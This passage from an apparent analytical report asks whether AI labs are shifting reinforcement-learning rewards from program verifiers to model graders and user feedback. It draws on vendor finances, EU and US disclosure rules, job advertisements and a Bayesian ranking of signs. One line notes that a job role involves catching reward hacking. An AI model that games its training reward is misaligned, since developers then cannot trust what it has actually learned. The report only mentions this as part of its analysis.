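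The gross figure is a better measure of what laboratories spend than the net figure, which is more useful to investors valuing a vendor. The gross figure also makes vendors easier to compare. Foody said in TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* that Surge and Scale count their revenue the same way.

Mercor's valuation comes from the $750 million funding round it announced on 10 November 2026, reported in CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Figures for the other vendors are older. *Feeding the machine*, a feature from December 2025, reports Surge's and Scale's revenue for 2024, and Exame's *Fundada por bolsistas, startup de IA já vale US$ 10 bilhões* (2025) gives a valuation for Turing.

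| Company | Revenue | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in the first half of 2026 | $20 billion, November 2026 |
| Surge AI | Over $1 billion in 2024 | About $24 billion, a Forbes estimate from 2026 |
| Scale AI | $870 million in 2024 | About $29 billion, June 2025 |
| Turing | – | Over $2 billion, September 2025 |

More recent estimates for Scale differ, and neither comes from a strong source. Futurum Group's *Mercor’s Acquisition of Deeptune* puts revenue at $1.13 billion, while the blogger selinasstack's *Mercor* repeats a report that the run rate was passing $2 billion by the end of 2025.

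Some of Mercor's growth probably came from business that Scale lost. Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, and Google and OpenAI then stopped working with Scale, according to Exame. A laboratory that moves a contract from Scale to Mercor increases Mercor's revenue without changing how it trains its models. Mercor has lost business for similar reasons. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

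### A small sum beside computing power

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute in 2026, which was about $19 billion, roughly twice the 2025 figure. One billion dollars is about 5 per cent of the 2026 projection.

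The comparison is rough because the two companies differ in size and the first figure is a plan that Anthropic discussed, not confirmed spending. But Mercor's sales suggest something similar. All its model-developing customers together paid it 559 million dollars in six months, about 6 per cent of what OpenAI alone would spend on research computing in half a year.

Spending on research computing also covers pretraining and experiments unrelated to reinforcement learning, so environments must account for a larger share of the cost of RL alone. Even a small share of the budget can have a large influence on the model, since a badly written rubric can misdirect computing that costs more than the rubric did.

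### Why total revenue cannot settle the question

Vendors' revenue can grow by the same amount whether a laboratory is moving towards closed verifiers or towards model graders. For example, a laboratory that spends $40 million a year on rubrics and $60 million on tests might triple its total spending on experts to $300 million. If it then spends $60 million on rubrics and $240 million on tests, the share spent on rubrics falls from 40 to 20 per cent, and the laboratory moves towards closed verifiers. If it instead keeps spending on tests at $60 million and puts $240 million into rubrics, their share rises to 80 per cent, and it moves towards model graders.

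A breakdown of spending by product would be far more informative than the total, though the most expensive product may be the least informative. A copy of a complex office application can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it works equally well with a program or a model as the judge, so buying one doesn't show which the developer uses. It does show that the developer intends to keep training in a sandbox.

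Vendors' accounts also omit some open-world signals. Kourabi and Patel point out that coding-tool companies such as Cursor and Windsurf can select training material from their own users' data instead of assembling it by hand. A laboratory that trained mainly on its customers' data might buy less from Mercor, or it might keep buying rubrics and environments to make each model good enough to release.

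The total spending still suggests that laboratories don't expect training on mathematics and existing code to improve models at everything else. If they did, they would have little reason to pay lawyers and consultants to write tasks. The spending better fits Toner's milder guess that each field would still need hundreds or thousands of hand-made examples.

In September, Mercor (2026) published a guide describing training on that scale. The company trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,928 expert-written tasks in fields such as corporate law and management consulting. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11 to 27.29 per cent. At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, such a training set would cost about $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Mercor made both the training tasks and the test as part of its APEX-Agents series, so the result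 shows that expert-written tasks can teach a model similar work, but offers little evidence about other kinds of work.

### What is known of the product mix

No large vendor publishes revenue broken down by tests, rubrics and environments. The evidence comes from interviews, acquisitions and product descriptions, and most of it is from people with a commercial interest.

In September 2025 Foody described a move away from olympiad mathematics and academic science questions towards the work of engineers, bankers and consultants. Such work is harder to score, so experts write rubrics and other success criteria for models to optimise against. According to TBPN Digest's (2025) summary of the interview, he called this the defining trend in frontier training for the next year or two. He said laboratories still collected traditional thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that this work was changing.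 If he was right, the mix was moving towards model graders. His company sells experts' time, so he benefits when laboratories believe they need rubrics.

Barber and Denain's interviewees also reported strong growth in business tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and one thought that mathematics might be shrinking. One founder expected business tasks to "explode" because they are valuable and quantifiable. Many of these tasks have results that a program can check, such as a changed database entry, so moving from mathematics to office work does not necessarily mean moving away from closed verifiers.

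By 2026, investors and vendors were emphasising environments. In *Investing in Deeptune*, Mascorro and Casado (2026) described a shift from fixed sets of human-annotated data to engineered environments. They work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had just led a $43 million funding round for Deeptune, a New York start-up that builds simulated office software. Mercor bought Deeptune that July for an undisclosed price. Lazarus (2026) reported that Foody had personally invested in the start-up a few months earlier.

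In its announcement, Mercor (2026) argued that models can now learn almost any task "that can be clearly defined and scored", and that the main constraint is the supply of environments. According to *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026), Deeptune has recreated hundreds of business applications, and Mercor's experts write the tasks and the verifiers that decide whether an agent has completed them. Mercor had already bought Sepal AI, another company that builds environments and evaluations (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026).

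These purchases are fairly strong evidence that Mercor expects laboratories to keep training agents in sandboxes, since it spent its own money. They are weaker evidence about what will judge the agents' work, because "verifier" can mean a program that inspects a database, and vendors may also use the word for a model that applies a rubric.

Surge's products have the same ambiguity. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) presents a simulated customer-support company with 23 tools and more than 2,500 records and other entities. Experts wrote the rubric for each task, and leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 met every criterion on fewer than 35 per cent of tasks. After one pass through the training tasks, the open model GLM 4.6 improved from 25.37 to 36.76 per cent on tasks it had not seen. A laboratory that bought Corecraft would get both a sandbox and expert-written rubrics, but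 it could reasonably record the whole purchase under "environments".

Rubrics, or lists of criteria, can be useful even for work that programs can check, because they allow partial credit. Surge AI describes training a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on office tasks. When the model had to meet every criterion to earn a reward, only 16.8 per cent of the training tasks produced any reward. When it received credit for each criterion separately, the figure rose to 82.7 per cent. Growing sales of rubrics could therefore reflect demand for partial credit as well as for open-ended judgement.

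Vendors often don't know how customers use their products. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumbered requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. But a founder said it would be "pretty hard" to say how much laboratories use environments for reinforcement learning and how much to generate examples for a model to imitate. Another founder thought laboratories behind the frontier preferred imitation, which is easier to set up. Even a complete list of a vendor's sales would not show what share of training used each kind of reward.

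### Sales to Chinese laboratories

American vendors also sell to Chinese developers, including some whose published recipes appear in the previous section. ChinaTalk puts these sales at roughly half a billion dollars and says that "a chunk" of the data is RL environments. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, the Bosnian edition's account of a Forbes report from August 2026, had earlier given a similar estimate, stating that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about 500 million dollars a year with American data-labelling companies.

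Two entrepreneurs in the industry gave Forbes that figure. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk says they based it on market estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers data labelling in general, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that Forbes gave no separate amount for environments.

Mercor received about 2 per cent of its second-quarter revenue from China, which would be about 40 million dollars a year at its June run rate. AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, reportedly earns half of its 100 million dollars in annual revenue there. These known sales add up to about 90 million dollars a year, less than a fifth of the estimated total. Surge may account for much of the rest. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Zhipu, and that these environments played a major part in improving Kimi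 K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6.

Resale makes revenue an even poorer guide to the amount of training. Forbes describes standard datasets that vendors sell to many buyers. A vendor that sells the same 1,000 tasks to five laboratories can earn five times as much without hiring another expert. With exclusive products, a laboratory instead pays extra for tasks that no competitor can use. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to reach Chinese developers.

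### Work that moves in-house

Laboratories also build environments themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A laboratory that does the work itself avoids the vendor's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. It may also know more than any vendor about some subjects, such as AI research. The environments built in-house are therefore unlikely to be typical of all environments, and vendors' sales may never include the rewards a laboratory most wants to hide.

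Mercor's plans could strengthen the incentive. 茄子 reports that Mercor expects its gross margin to rise to 46 per cent in 2027 and 56 per cent in 2030. If prices and experts' pay stay linked, customers would pay more for Mercor's part of the work. Stephanie Palazzolo wrote in The Information's *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion* that data start-ups seem to have no lasting advantage over competitors and that their boom may soon pass. At some laboratories, including Anthropic, individual teams or researchers have often arranged their own contracts, worth from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. A new vendor can grow quickly on a few such contracts, so its early revenue may reflect only researchers' willingness to try its product.

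Mercor expects to earn more from AI start-ups and large companies than from foundation-model developers by 2028, and expects the developers' share of its revenue to fall below a third by 2030. If that happens, its total revenue will be a weaker indicator of spending on frontier training than it is now, because more of it will come from customers such as a bank paying to test a customer-service agent.

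### Models that do the experts' work

Vendors and laboratories can also replace some experts with models. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries. This suggests that models already do a substantial part of the company's work, but it does not show that models cost more than experts, because the salary figure excludes contractors.

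*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a June 2026 overview by Jxzhangjhu, argues that people cannot write thousands more tasks for every field, so developers need ways to generate environments automatically. Cursor's large increase in synthetic tasks is one example. ChinaTalk adds that a vendor's product loses value as models improve, because a developer may eventually be able to have GPT-6 Astra make slides, or even the slide-making environment.

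Rubrics may be easy to automate too. In the experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, rubrics a model wrote from reference answers worked about as well as those physicians wrote. Mercor maintains that experts will remain irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law. That may well be true, but Mercor's business also depends on it. If laboratories start generating most of their rubrics with models, they could rely much more on model graders while paying vendors less, so a fall in Mercor's revenue would be as hard to interpret as its growth.

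## Which observable signs would show the direction of change?

Developers don't publish what share of their training relies on each kind of reward, so outsiders have to infer any shift from indirect signs. A sign is useful if it is more likely when developers are moving towards open-world signals than when they are not. Rising spending on experts is a poor sign because it is about equally likely in both cases.

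Bayes' rule shows how far a sign should change someone's belief:

odds after seeing the sign = odds before × (chance of the sign if there is a shift ÷ chance of the sign if there is none)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a shift is happening. A sign that is equally likely with or without a shift leaves that estimate unchanged. A sign that is five times as likely with a shift raises it to 83 per cent, or odds of 5 to 1. The same sign would raise a more sceptical reader's estimate from 20 to 56 per cent.

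The absence of a sign can be evidence too. The table starts from even odds and uses invented probabilities.

| Chance of the sign if there is a shift | Chance if there is none | Belief after seeing it | Belief after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 83% | 36% |
| 5% | 1% | 83% | 49% |

The bottom row describes a case like that of a secretive laboratory. If a company would rarely announce that it trains on customers' behaviour, an announcement would be strong evidence of such training, but its silence would be almost no evidence against it.

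Rewards differ in four ways: who or what judges, where the model acts, how long the reward is delayed, and whether the criterion is fixed in advance. Each sign also has to be tied to one of these, because one can change without the others.

### What the law makes developers disclose

None of the main disclosure rules in the European Union, California and New York appears to require developers to publish the sources of their rewards. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary must use the template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August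 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

The template sorts data by source rather than by how it was used in training, so rewards fall under headings that also cover other things.

| Source of the reward | Heading in the EU template | What else belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Program | None | – |
| Model grader | Synthetic data | Another model's answers, used as examples |
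| Paid human rater | Other sources | Scanned books and other offline material |
| User's reaction | User data | Prompts and conversations |
| Laboratory result | None of its own | – |

The European Commission doesn't require developers to disclose their exact mix of sources, partly to protect trade secrets. So a developer that used model graders for half of its reinforcement learning could tick the same box as one that only copied another model's answers.

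In one entry of the template, developers must give the date of their latest training data and indicate whether the model keeps training on new data after that date (continual learning). They must update the summary every six months, or sooner if new data changes it materially. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a model could go through almost 900 versions in six months.

The completed summaries for two leading models show how little this reveals. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) answers "no" to whether the company trained on users' interactions with the model, but "yes" for its other products, adding that it may use interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 answers "yes" to both questions. It mentions feedback buttons, chats and coding sessions that users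 agree to share, and employees' use of unreleased models.

The answers may differ because the companies read the question differently. OpenAI may have taken "the AI model" to mean Astra itself, which had no public users before its release. Neither company said whether users' reactions served as rewards, as training data for a grader or as a source of tasks. Anthropic disclosed that it used "prompts and preference data" in reinforcement learning, but gave no amounts. Neither company mentioned training on new data after the latest date it gave.

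The AI Accountability Lab grades these summaries in *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026 it had found 80, and had identified 46 other models that seemed to need one but for which it could find none. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5's a C, and gave both a D+ for usefulness. In *Claude Opus 5*, the lab criticizes Anthropic for not listing the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data. But even a perfect summary would not show how much training relied on each reward, because the template doesn't require it.

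The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models is voluntary but goes further. Its *Model Documentation Form* calls for a description, in about 400 words, of the training methods and what the model is "designed to optimise for". A full answer could name tests, graders and users' reactions. However, this part goes only to the AI Office and national authorities, on request, and they must keep it confidential. The form also has space for only a single total for training compute, so even a regulator would have to request a breakdown separately.

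Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 3111 has required developers to publish a description of their training data. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) reports 12 required disclosures, including the sources and owners of the data and the number of data points. Conventus Law also mentions the use of synthetic data. These items all describe datasets, so a developer could describe its training prompts in full without revealing what scored the answers.

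Two other laws, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, apply to developers of the largest models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that both laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, which focus on catastrophic risk. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists more basic information for the reports, such as the release date and supported languages.

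According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the New York law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used for reinforcement learning. A developer near the threshold therefore has to know how much computing power its reinforcement learning used, but the definition requires only a total. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the law gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to make rules. It is unclear whether those powers extend to details of training.

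### What laboratories are hiring for

Job advertisements are more current than legal disclosures, but vaguer. OpenAI's advertisement for a *Research Engineer, Codex*, online in early December 2026, describes a team that builds environments, graders and feedback loops for the company's agents. The hire might "translate product signal into model improvements" or work on training in "production-like environments". "Product signal" could equally mean a reward computed from users' behaviour or a list of complaints that engineers turn into new sandbox tasks.

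OpenAI is also hiring for work that would rely less on people. Its October advertisement for a *Researcher, Synthetic RL* is for a team that develops self-play, simulators and synthetic feedback. Together, the two advertisements suggest that OpenAI is pursuing several kinds of reward at once.

Anthropic's job advertisements are similarly mixed. *Research Engineer, Code RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) offers $500,000 to $850,000 a year to people who can build environments, reward signals and verifiers for code. It also links to a job building "ultra-realistic" environments for long tasks. The role in *Research Engineer, Environment* includes evaluating rewards designed by outside vendors and catching reward hacking. *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* mentions training on "real organizational data and workflows", but a program in a sandbox can score work on real documents.

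The most suggestive wording is in an Anthropic job advertisement from early 2026, *Full-Stack Software Engineer, Reinforcement Learning*, which lists "long-horizon tasks and continual learning" as one of the four goals of the company's reinforcement-learning organisation. This is good evidence of research interest, but it doesn't show that any product learns continually. None of these advertisements is for a team dedicated to updating models from live use.

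Much of the vocabulary is consistent with either direction of change. Barber and Denain, for example, use "grader" for both a unit test and a model that applies a rubric. Suppose a laboratory had a 95 per cent chance of advertising for people to build graders if a shift were under way, and a 90 per cent chance if it were not. Seeing the advertisement would raise the estimated probability of a shift from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent.

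Several job advertisements may also amount to one piece of evidence. OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* describes its team in almost the same words as the Codex advertisement. Two independent signs, each five times as likely if a shift is happening as if it isn't, would raise a 50 per cent belief in the shift to 96 per cent. If a recruiter copied the text of one advertisement into the other, the second adds almost nothing and the belief should stay near 83 per cent.

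### Ten signs, from most to least informative

The order below is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured how likely each sign is with and without a shift.

| What to observe | Dimension | Moving towards open-world signals | Staying with closed verifiers | Latest reading | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How often developers update production models from users' reactions | Judge | Leading models get regular updates with reactions as rewards | Updates come from sandbox training | Jackson and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours at Cursor; no public account of one for Claude or GPT-6 | Frequent releases may contain only sandbox training |
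| 2. Partnerships that return outcomes | Delay | Partners send back results weeks later for training | Partners supply software or tasks | Terms not public | Results may serve only as tests |
| 3. Rewards in technical reports | Judge | Graders and users score a growing share | Programs score most work | More kinds of reward than in early 2025, few proportions | "Verifiable" can include model graders |
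| 4. Rules on live network access in training | Place | Models act on live sites | Models use stored copies | OpenAI bans live access for frontier training | The ban is a security measure |
| 5. Computing power spent on grading | Judge | Model graders use a growing share | Model graders use little | No public breakdown | Graders may become cheaper |
| 6. Changes to criteria during training | Fixed criterion | Models revise criteria as they train | Developers set tests beforehand | DeepSeek-V4 applies rubrics to its own work, so its standard can change | Developers also repair faulty tests |
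| 7. Mix of products from vendors | Judge | Rubrics and ratings gain share | Tests and answer keys gain share | Sales growing, no breakdown | One package can contain both |
| 8. User data in EU summaries | Judge | Developers describe reactions as rewards | Developers report no user data | Anthropic answered "yes" twice, OpenAI once | The data may supply tasks or examples |
| 9. Data-use terms | Judge | Companies claim wider rights to train on use | Rights stay the same or narrow | Cursor may train on data from users with Privacy Mode off | Companies may claim rights they don't use |
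| 10. Job advertisements | Place | Teams to update models from live use | Teams to build simulators | Many environment roles, no dedicated online-learning team | The same words fit both |

The strongest sign would be regular model updates based on users' reactions, because a developer has little reason to build a system for this except to train on open-world signals. How often the updates happen matters less than whether the reactions supply the reward, since longer tasks would slow the updates anyway.

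Partnerships could be almost as informative if their terms were public. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biology laboratories, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe, which handle online shopping and payments. They don't know the details but think the partners often help create environments or tasks. In that case, the model could practise on a copy of Benchling's software while a program checks its entries. It would be much stronger evidence of a shift if a contract required laboratories to send back the results of experiments the model designed, or a shop to report whether customers kept what an agent bought for them.

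OpenAI's ban on live access rules out rewards for acting on live websites, but lifting the ban would not show that OpenAI had begun to use such rewards.

The computing power used for grading could fall even as reliance on model graders grows. If a developer switches to a model grader that uses a fifth as much computing power per task and applies it to twice as many tasks of the same kind, the total falls by 60 per cent while reliance on model graders doubles.

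Legal documents about data rank low as evidence partly because they may describe only some of a developer's methods. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* describes reinforcement learning as a process in which human reviewers evaluate a model's responses. That passage leaves out the verifiers that Anthropic hires engineers to build.

### The disclosure that would be worth most

The most valuable figure a laboratory could publish is the share of its RL compute that depends on each source of reward. This should include the compute used to produce rollouts, grade them and update the model. Outsiders could then measure a shift from closed verifiers to open-world signals directly, instead of inferring it from sales or advertisements. The invented figures below show what such a disclosure might look like.

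| Source of the reward | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 80% | 60% |
| Model graders | 18% | 33% |
| Users' reactions | 2% | 5% |
| Physical or market outcomes | 0% | 2% |

This developer would be moving towards open-world signals, mainly by using more model graders. If its total RL compute tripled over the same year, the compute devoted to rewards from programs would still grow by 125 per cent, from 80 units to 180. A forecaster who expected closed verifiers to keep expanding would therefore be right, as would one who expected graders to take a larger share.

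The categories would need firmer definitions than "verifiable" has in current technical reports. Tasks that mix reward types would need their own category, and a model distilled from specialist models would need a figure for each specialist's training. A separate figure for rollouts on live systems would also help, because a model grader can score work done inside or outside a sandbox.

Companies could protect their training recipes by publishing ranges instead of exact figures, as they already do in the EU for the size of their training data. The EU ranges are too wide to reveal much. OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the highest option for text, "more than 10 trillion" tokens. A breakdown of training compute in bands of 10 percentage points would be precise enough to show a large shift from one model to the next. Developers already have to estimate their total training compute for regulators,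 so the main drawback of publishing a breakdown would probably be what it revealed to competitors.
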